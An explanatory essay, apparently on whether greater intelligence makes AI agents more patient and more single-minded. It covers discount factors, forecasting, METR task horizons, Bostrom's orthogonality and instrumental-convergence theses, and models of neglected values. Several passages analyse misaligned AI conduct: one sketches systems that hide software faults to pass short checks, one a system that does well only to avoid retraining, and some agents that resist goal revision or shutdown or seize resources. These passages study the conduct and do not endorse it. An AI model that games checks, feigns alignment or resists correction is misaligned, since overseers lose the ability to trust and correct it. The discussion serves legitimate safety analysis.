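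Suppose a robot can have either 1 point now or 5 points in 20 steps' time. If its discount factor γ is 0.9, the later prize is worth 5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.6 today, so the robot takes the single point. If γ is 0.99, the later prize is worth about 4.1, so the robot waits. With a faster processor and a perfect map, the robot with γ = 0.9 would still take the single point, even if it were certain that the 5 points would be there. Better computation might even make it less likely to wait, since a robot that is bad at arithmetic could wait by mistake.

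Since its degree of patience is part of its goal, the impatient robot has no reason to raise its γ either. A higher γ would lead it to give up rewards that it now prefers.

The discount factor doesn't always match what anyone wants. A designer who cares only about the final score in a game may still train the agent with γ at 0.99, because learning from very distant rewards tends to be slow and unstable. A better training method might let the designer raise γ, and the next agent would plan further ahead. But it would do so because the designer changed the objective, not because of the agent's intelligence.

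The Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, adds up all the reward an agent collects, regardless of when it arrives. An agent that predicts perfectly but always takes the early reward will therefore lose points in every environment that gives more reward for waiting. By this measure, a more intelligent agent does tend to behave more patiently, but only because Legg and Hutter gave every agent the same goal. The impatient robot would get a low score even though it fully achieves its own goal.

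### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

The best argument for a link between intelligence and patience is that much apparent impatience is poor foresight. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show that agents who care about next year as much as today can still seem impatient because they foresee the future poorly. In one of their examples, a driver sees a pothole in the distance, thinks it is small, and realises too late that it is large. Her mistake doesn't show that she is indifferent to future damage to her car.

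In their model, an agent has to judge how good a future event will be. It imagines the event and arrives at an estimate that is right on average but noisy, and the further away the event, the noisier the estimate. The agent also knows how good events of this kind usually are. It combines the two, and the noisier its estimate, the more it relies on the usual value. If good and bad events of this kind balance out, the usual value is zero, and the agent shrinks its estimate towards zero. When the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the distance in time, t, this amounts on average to multiplying the event's true value by

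D(t) = 1/(1 + at)

Here a is the variance of the noise for an event one step away, divided by the variance in how good such events really are. Someone who watched only the agent's choices would think it discounts the future, although it has no preference for earlier rewards.

If an event ten months away has a true value of 100, a poor forecaster with a = 0.1 gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.50 and values it at about 50. A better forecaster with a = 0.01 gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.91 and values it at about 91. Offered 60 today instead, the poor forecaster will usually accept and the better one will usually wait, even though they are equally patient. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that more intelligent people may imagine the future more times and average the results. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, the same ratio as between the two forecasters'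 values of a.

The formula also reproduces a familiar inconsistency in human choices. Suppose the poor forecaster must choose between 60 in twenty months and 100 in thirty. The weights are 1/3 and 1/4, so the options seem to be worth 20 and 25, and the forecaster plans to wait for the 100. Twenty months later, the choice is between 60 immediately and 100 in ten months. The weight on the 100 is now 1/2, so it seems to be worth only 50, and the forecaster takes the 60.

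Economists often explain such reversals as a lack of self-control. Someone who knows they have this weakness should be willing to pay to bind themselves in advance, for example with a savings account they can't withdraw from early. The agents in the model would never pay for this, because they change their minds only when they can see the options more clearly. In most of the experiments that Gabaix and Laibson review, people showed little interest in such commitments and would pay little or nothing for them. That fits the model, but it would equally fit people who lack self-control and don't realise it.

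Stronger evidence comes from individuals who seem patient in one setting and impatient in another. In an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden that Gabaix and Laibson describe, monkeys made abstract choices on a computer between earlier and later rewards, and behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value with every second of delay. The same monkeys hardly discounted at all when they made choices with similar timing while searching for food. If they had a fixed taste for early rewards, they should have shown it in both tasks. People's discount rates also correlate only weakly across different kinds of decisions. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing a tedious job between now and later chose more patiently than people who had to decide at once.

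These findings suggest that some impatience comes from poor foresight, but not that all of it does. Gabaix and Laibson circulated the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers. The lack of review matters little for the algebra, which anyone can check, but more for their quick survey of other people's experiments.

As Diebold (2017) noted, everything in the model depends on how the variance of forecast errors changes as events get further away. If distant events were no harder to judge than near ones, the agent would shrink all its estimates equally and would not seem impatient. To produce the constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning, the variance would have to grow exponentially with distance, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

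A further assumption is that the usual value is close to zero. Suppose a woman usually enjoys parties, with a usual value of 1 for her, and a friend invites her to a party ten months away that will be dull, with a value of 0.5. If she forecasts poorly, she would expect 0.75 on average, halfway between the truth and the usual value. If she forecasts better, she would expect about 0.55 and would give up less today in order to go, so better foresight makes her look less patient. Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting. They think the usual value will often be near zero, since good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event takes time away from something else.

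Even when these assumptions hold, better forecasts can remove only the apparent impatience. Suppose an agent also has a true discount factor of 0.9 a month. It then gives an event ten months away a weight of 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 0.17 if it forecasts poorly and 0.35 × 0.91 ≈ 0.32 if it forecasts well. Even perfect foresight would raise the weight only to 0.35.

### Patience and foresight in repeated games

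When agents interact, patience and foresight can have opposite effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3.

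Now suppose they play over and over with no known end, and each threatens to defect for ever once the other has defected. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the threat works when γ is at least 0.5. With γ at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. With γ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat fails however clever the players are. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even two very patient players will do best to defect every time if each expects the other to do the same.

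Suppose instead that both players know there will be exactly 100 rounds, and that each cares about every round equally. In round 100 there is no future left to protect, so both will defect. Both can work this out in advance, so nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, and they will defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and all the way back to the start, so both players defect in every round and earn 100 points each. Two players who cooperated throughout would get 300 each. Two players who could think only three rounds ahead might cooperate through round 97 and then defect, which would earn them 294 each, much more than players who can see all the way to the end.

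But backward induction only works if each player is confident that the other will follow it. Suppose a player thinks her partner will probably always defect, but that there is a small chance he is loyal, meaning that he will cooperate until she defects. She can find out by cooperating in the first round. If he is loyal, she can cooperate through round 99, defect in round 100 and collect 302 points, compared with 104 if she had defected from the start. If he always defects, she loses one point by trying. Cooperating first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that he is loyal is more than 1 in 199.

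So the effect of foresight on defection depends on what the player foresees. A player who is good at predicting people, as well as analysing the rules, will often cooperate for almost the whole game.

### Intelligence and patience in people

Psychologists measure patience by offering people choices such as $50 today or $60 in a month, then using many such answers to estimate how quickly money loses value for them as the delay grows. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay Discounting and Intelligence*, combined 24 studies that had compared this rate with scores on intelligence tests. They found an average correlation of about −0.23, so people with higher scores tended to discount the future less. Squaring this correlation shows that test scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in discounting, so many people must be more or less patient than their scores would predict.

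The correlation also doesn't show whether foresight or patience is responsible. Gabaix and Laibson count the correlation as evidence for their model, in which people who imagine the future more accurately should discount it less. But skill at arithmetic could also explain it. Someone who turns down $50 today for $60 in a month earns 20% in that month, so anyone who can borrow at a lower rate should wait, even if they want to spend the money immediately. People who score well on tests may be quicker to notice this. Income is another possible explanation, since people with lower scores may have lower incomes on average, and someone whose rent is due on Friday has a good reason to take the $50.

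Comparing the same people over time would avoid some of these problems. Gabaix and Laibson cite one study in which people who drank less alcohol became more patient, and they treat sobriety as a rise in effective intelligence. But alcohol affects self-control as well as thinking, so this result doesn't separate foresight from patience either.

An experiment on repeated games comes closer to isolating foresight. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave people a pattern-puzzle test and divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The members of each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another for money. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so players could not reason backwards from a known last round.

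The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. The difference disappeared when the experimenters made another round less likely.

The games lasted minutes, so a preference for money this week over money next month can hardly explain the result. The higher-scoring players cooperated more only when the game was likely to go on long enough, so they weren't simply nicer. They seem to have been better at learning how a defection now would affect later rounds, which is a kind of foresight. The experiment therefore supports the idea that intelligence helps people take the future into account, but not the idea that it makes them care about the future more.

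### How much foresight there is to gain

How far intelligence can extend foresight depends on the world as well as the agent. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every day. A forecaster who halves the error in today's measurements can predict one day further equally well. One who makes the measurements a thousand times more accurate gains about ten days.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that predictions about companies and countries become less accurate further into the future, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence is most useful at middle distances. They cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to skip questions so easy that a simple rule will answer them and questions so hard that nobody can do better than chance. If they are right,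 an AI engineer would have a large advantage over a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller one over a human chief executive. They doubt that a firm with a human in charge of AI engineers and advisers would lose to a firm run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet those company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on processing information quickly, at which AI is likely to excel.

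A commenter called this the essay's weakest point. Boards choose chief executives for experience and other qualities besides test scores, and they don't always choose well, so the commenter argued that the average score of those chosen is weak evidence of how much intelligence helps them. If anything, the commenter added, their high pay and above-average scores suggest that ability matters. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay and that good evidence on the question is very hard to find. He still thought a human leader might make up for any shortfall by using AI systems built for short tasks.

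Another commenter thought the comparison with chaotic systems was wrong. Weather moves within limits, so a small error eventually spreads over the whole range. Wealth and technology have no such limits on the scale that matters, and they have grown steadily for a long time. The reply was that a simple rule already predicts a steady trend well, and the rest of the future is mostly noise. But predicting a trend is different from exploiting it. A woman who saves for old age doesn't need to know what will happen in any particular year, and an agent that expects general growth can likewise plan for it. So poor long-range forecasts limit how detailed a long plan can usefully be more than how far ahead an agent can aim.

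One commenter also argued that if extra intelligence adds almost nothing to long-term strategy, as the essay claims, then humans must already be close to the best possible performance, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at just that point. The essay's argument, however, requires only that the remaining advantage be small compared with what human leaders can get from AI advisers. Another commenter did not believe the claim, but argued that even if it were true, a superintelligent machine could still be dangerous, because it would make short plans in areas where it had an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

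### Whether training produces long-term goals

Barak and Edelman make a separate argument about how far ahead a trained system's goals reach. They expect developers to train most powerful systems on short tasks, because a reward that arrives only after many steps gives the system little to learn from. If every step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, for example, about 60% of attempts get through 10 steps but only 0.6% get through 100.

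They argue that a system trained on short tasks has no reason to acquire long-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict one word at a time. If GPT-3 were trying to maximize its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" again and again. The first few repetitions would be hard to predict and would score badly, but later ones would be easy to predict and would score almost perfectly. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded it for scoring worse on one word to score better on later ones.

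The commenter who criticised the Swedish evidence thought that short tasks could still produce long-term goals. For example, a company might train AI systems to write software and score them by how well the software runs in the first hour. Some systems might learn to hide faults during that hour. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains them not to do it, systems that stop cheating will pass, but so will systems that cheat only in ways nobody would discover weeks later. The company may therefore end up with a system that takes account of what happens weeks afterwards, even though it only wanted an hour's work. The commenter guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the same methods. One reply was that companies would have strong reasons to notice, since software with hidden faults would cost them money.

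The other possibility is that a system already has some long-term goal, perhaps by accident. If it understands that its developers will change it if it gets poor results, it has a reason to do well on every short task to keep its goal. Its results would then look like those of a system that cares only about the task. The commenter put the chance of a serious and stubborn problem of this kind at about 25%. Edelman replied that a system aiming directly at the short task would probably score higher, because it would not have to work out each time how doing well served a distant purpose. He added that his and Barak's thesis would fail only if such cases were the rule rather than occasional accidents.

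Intelligence matters in both stories, since an unintelligent system could not hide its faults for weeks or guess what training would do to it. But intelligence doesn't create the long-term goal in either. In the software company, the corrections favour systems that look further ahead, and in the other story the system has the goal from the start. Someone who expects advanced AI to be patient therefore needs an argument about how developers will train it, not just a forecast of how intelligent it will be.

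### METR's task-length measurements

The best-known figures on AI and long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit updates as it tests new systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do many tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

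The horizon is an average across tasks, not a point beyond which the system fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and the new set includes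 much longer ones.

The horizon in these results measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a longer horizon isn't evidence that AI systems plan further ahead. METR points out that it doesn't represent how long a system can work on its own, and that systems usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A long task also doesn't necessarily require thinking far into the future. Translating a thick novel takes months but consists largely of decisions about the sentence in front of the translator, while writing a will requires thinking several decades ahead, though it may take only an hour.

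METR excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is to repair a complicated program in which every fix reveals a new fault. The system must keep track of what it has already tried, and it may fail simply because it acts inconsistently. But it can often succeed by looking only a few steps ahead at a time.

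The measurements contain even less information about patience. METR checks whether a system completes a task, but never makes it choose between a small success now and a larger one later. A system that cared only about the current task could therefore get the same score as one that cared about the next century. To measure patience, researchers would have to offer such choices repeatedly and vary the delay, as psychologists do with people. To measure foresight, they would ask for forecasts over different periods and check how quickly accuracy falls as the period gets longer.

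The time horizon is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

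The human times are uncertain too, partly because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), took this uncertainty into account. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of improvement is therefore more certain than any claim that a particular system can do a week's work.

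METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes long projects difficult for people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences from ordinary work that METR has acknowledged. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, since steady improvement on difficult programming tasks is relevant at least to the future of programmers. But his list matters a great deal for foresight, because other people's reactions and irreversible mistakes are two of the main reasons to think ahead.

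Records of real work show shorter horizons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. That would put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

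In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI estimated both how long its tasks would take people and how often its agents succeeded, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, both sets of figures show rapid progress, and Naam mainly objects to reading METR's line as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

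METR's latest tests include some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The outlet's explanation, which is close to Barak and Edelman's, is that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Designing a useful test requires some idea of what future systems will be able to do, so it depends more on foresight than repairing a program does, though a bad design may also reflect poor judgement about what is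 worth testing.

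## Whether maximising utility means pursuing one goal

The last step of the argument is that greater intelligence leads to greater single-mindedness. Critics suspect that this step is supported only by the picture of an agent endlessly increasing one number.

### The charge of monomania

One number can represent several goals, as the example of the woman who weighed pay against holidays showed. A careless critic misses this, but a more careful one objects to how a maximiser behaves. It always prefers a slightly larger number to a slightly smaller one, so it never has enough. It ranks outcomes the same way whatever happens to it, and it treats anything outside the ranking as raw material. We would worry about the sanity of a person who lived like this before we admired his intelligence. The critic concludes that the superintelligence of the doomsday stories is a clever maniac and tells us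 little about what intelligence is like.

The forum post *AI agents have contextual utility functions* attributes the monomania to the assumption that an agent has a single, constant utility function to maximise, and so a ranking that never changes. The post rejects that assumption, though it accepts that AI systems want things and that a superintelligence that wanted to escape and kill everyone could probably do so. Whether real agents have utility functions is a separate question from what would follow if they did.

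### Bostrom's two theses

The critics mainly target two claims that Bostrom (2012) set out and briefly defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. For example, an agent could be superb at all of this and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

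The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. He argues that even if some beliefs could motivate an agent alone, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never form them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still plan brilliantly, and that his planning is what matters for predicting what he will do.

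Bostrom limits the thesis by noting that a very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and that an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that all of them would be easy to build. The thesis therefore allows for highly intelligent agents with a single goal or with many.

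His second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi next century has a reason to still exist then. It also has reasons to keep its present goal, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources. Bostrom gives exceptions to most of these. An agent might change its goals, for example, by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it. More intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it finds a good rock and attaches itself.

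Bostrom makes fewer concessions about resources, at least for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch might open up much of the universe, so even a small benefit would justify the launch. Impatience need not stop it from launching more probes later. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight today to either the resources that a probe launched a hundred years from now would gain or those that the launch would use. Bostrom allows that a very impatient agent might never do the research that such probes require.

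Steve Omohundro had reached similar conclusions in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" towards such things. Bostrom quotes his definition of these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return but do so every year to avoid trouble. An agent could likewise gather resources without having an urge to do so.

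The best-known illustration of both claims is the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives it a utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the whole life of the universe. This agent is a monomaniac by any definition. But according to a historical note in the same article, its inventors chose paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine or have strong feelings about it. Many readers took the story to be about a machine that obeys a foolish order, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine that ends up with a different goal from the one its makers tried to give it.

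### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and can use each to make one unit of either a or b. If its utility is 2a + b, a unit spent on a is always worth 2 and a unit spent on b is always worth 1, however much of either it already has. So it spends everything on a and gets 200, where an even split would give 150. The agent values b, and would make b if it couldn't make a, but in practice it acts like a monomaniac.

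Now suppose the agent's utility is √a + √b. Each extra unit of a good then adds less utility than the one before. Spending everything on a gives √100 = 10, while an even split gives √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, the most the agent can get. The agent can improve any uneven split by moving a unit from the larger pile to the smaller.

Both agents maximise utility perfectly, but one looks obsessed and the other balanced because their utility functions have different shapes. More intelligence would not make the balanced agent obsessed. If it learned to get four times as much a from every unit of resources, it would spend 80% of its resources on a and still spend 20% on b.

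The balanced agent is fair to its own two goals, but it treats a good that neither utility function mentions exactly as the obsessive agent does. Suppose that a third good, c, is food for the people who live nearby, and that neither function includes it. Every unit spent on c is a unit lost to a or b, so both agents spend nothing on it. If the neighbours were living on 30 of the 100 units when the agent arrived, either agent would take those units, unless well-fed neighbours helped it to make a or b.

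### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point in a social-media post about people who describe the paperclip maximiser as "monomaniacal". He wrote that writers give the machine one goal to make the story easier to follow. It could also want staples and giant clocks, or a hundred things that each lose their appeal at a different rate, and the result would be the same as long as none of its goals was a universe full of conscious beings who enjoy themselves and care about one another.

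He added that people are monomaniacs in the same sense. Hardly anyone sorts dust into heaps with a prime number of specks in each. A creature that cared only about doing so would see everything humans care about as one strange obsession that no argument could change.

The example of c confirms his main point that an AI system doesn't need a single goal to be dangerous. A critic therefore cannot dismiss the danger by observing that intelligent beings have many goals. The reply also answers part of the complaint about constant utility functions. A constant function can rank eating above reading when an agent is hungry and below it when the agent is full, so the agent's behaviour can still change with its circumstances.

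But Yudkowsky goes too far when he claims that the number of goals makes no difference at all. He compares hoping that one goal in a hundred will favour people to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare, where a hundred attempts are as useless as one. This is right if each goal's chance of favouring people is minute. If it is one in a billion, the chance that at least one of a hundred goals does so is still only about one in ten million. But if each goal had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one favoured people would be 63%.

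The disagreement is therefore about the chance per goal, which training on human writing might greatly increase. Yudkowsky anticipates this too, and replies that monkeys typing common English letter combinations would be far more likely to produce Shakespeare but would still have practically no chance. The comparison assumes that an AI's concern for people would do them no good unless it were as exact as the text of a play.

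### Useful means and acceptable means

Having several goals can also restrain an agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. He gives himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little of it, just as most people hope for a monthly salary but very few want to rule the world.

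In terms of the 100 units, Thorstad's own utility function gives weight to c. His example shows that the usefulness of power is not enough to predict a power grab, but it does not show that an agent that gives other people no weight would be safe. Thorstad therefore asks why anyone should expect developers to build such an agent. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have a flawed goal but would endanger nobody. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it judged this loss worth accepting.

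Thorstad's evidence that developers will avoid such extremes is thin. He asked GPT-4o, which newer language models have long since surpassed, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer in conversation doesn't show what a more capable system would do if it had the means, and Thorstad notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

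He is more persuasive about attempts to prove convergence mathematically. The leading example is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can shut itself down and stay in one state for ever, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three states, each representing a different goal. In four of them the best state is in the room, so most of these goals favour staying switched on.

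Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He also argues that the same counting can favour harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of, say, ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. There are then twelve states, and the best one is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so most agents should go there and leave people alone. One could object that an intelligent agent would see the ten states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the argument that most agents would avoid shutdown is weaker too. This is a good reason not to rely on the counting, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's simpler observation that an agent with plans for next year usually has a reason to still exist then.

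### A small weight on people

Some agents care about people only slightly, neither ignoring them nor valuing them as much as Thorstad does. If such an agent's utility is √a + √b + 0.1√c, it gives c about half a unit out of the 100. If its utility is 2a + b + 0.1c, it gives c nothing, because every unit adds more utility elsewhere.

A very small share of the Sun's light might be enough for us, since the Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of it. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* nevertheless predicts that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would not leave a gap for us. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and he would not send that to a stranger who asked for it. Trade would not help either. Even if a biscuit were worth $77 to him, nobody could sell him one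 at that price, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

The comparison holds for an agent that gives people no weight. But suppose c is sunlight for the Earth. An agent with the square-root function and a weight of only 0.00003 on c would leave the Earth about as much light as it gets now. With the other function, even a weight of 0.9 would leave the Earth dark. So how quickly the agent's other goals lose their appeal as they are met can matter more than how much it cares about people.

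In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one side finds hope in the idea that an AI that cares a tiny bit about being nice might let people carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. The other side fears that such an AI would have strong opinions about how people should live, and would change people in ways as bad as murder.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares share this fear. They give their reasons in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the companion site to their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish, even if one person wished for everyone to die. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Preferences also interfere with one another. Humans who love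 nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might first alter them to suit its other preferences.

A small weight on c is thus different from a large weight on something that merely resembles c, and *If Anyone Builds It* shows the difference clearly. The site offers these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, so we can't infer from them how likely training is to miss its target. An AI that understood people well would know that they don't want one person's death wish to bind everybody, but the dispute is about whether it would care.

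### What happens to omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of neglected values. A person cares about several features of the world, and a robot's goal includes only some of them. The person always wants more of every feature, but all of them use up limited resources. The robot pursues its goal as far as those resources allow, and at first nobody can change the goal.

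Their first theorem generalises what happened to c. If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could do better by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on something in its goal, so the world would not yet have settled.

Their example is a service that recommends content to its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to increase only the first two, which are easier to measure. No level can fall below zero, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. The squares add up to 90, so the system can use the spare resources to raise the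 total to about 19.5. After that, it can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering diversity and well-being. It finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. The designers would have preferred 5 of each, for a total of 20.

In this example the person's loss is limited. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. A missing feature must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for the person. The second condition tends to hold when each gain in a feature is worth less than the last. It fails when one feature can fully replace another. For example, a woman who cares only about the sum of her two bank balances loses nothing when a robot moves all the money from one account to the other.

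The model leaves out the possibility that a neglected feature helps to achieve the goal. In the model, more well-being never brings in more revenue, but a real service that made its users miserable might lose them. A real system would therefore maintain some things that its goal doesn't mention, for as long as they helped to achieve it. The theorems also describe the end of the process, and a system that stopped early could leave everyone better off, as in the first stage of the example.

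Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged every feature that its goal doesn't mention. With a suitably chosen goal, any gain for the robot is then a gain for the person, but this requires the robot to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the goal at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. If it takes only what it can use, the person can name the features that currently matter most per unit of resources, let the robot improve them a little, and then choose again. By combining the two remedies, the person can in theory reach the best possible state.

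Revising the goal works only if the robot allows it. Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason not to allow it, since an agent whose goal changes will probably do less to achieve the goal it has now.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The function √a + √b keeps rising as a and b grow, but many needs can be fully met. After a good dinner, most people have no use for a second one. Suppose an agent wants 10 units of a and 10 of b and has no use for more of either. It needs only 20 of the 100 units and is indifferent to the other 80, so it has no reason to take them from its neighbours.

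Adding one more goal can undo this. If the agent also gains 0.001 for every unit of a fourth good, d, without limit, all 80 remaining units go to d. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied* makes this argument by contrasting a diver's need for oxygen with most people's wish for a better world. The diver will fight to reach the surface when the air runs out but doesn't hoard oxygen at home, while the wish for a better world is harder to satisfy. The site argues that a mixture of satisfiable and unsatisfiable wants is unsatisfiable as a whole, and that the more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. By the earlier calculation, if each of a hundred goals has a 1% chance of having no limit, the chance that at least one has none is 63%. Having many goals may therefore make an agent more likely both to care about people and to want everything they have.

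Even an agent with one modest goal might never stop pursuing it. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected utility is its probability of success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and that each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The probability of success rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and then to 0.9999, but it never reaches 1. Another inspection always raises expected utility, so the agent always has a reason to inspect again and to acquire the resources to do so. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could similarly keep guarding the car for ever in case someone repainted it.

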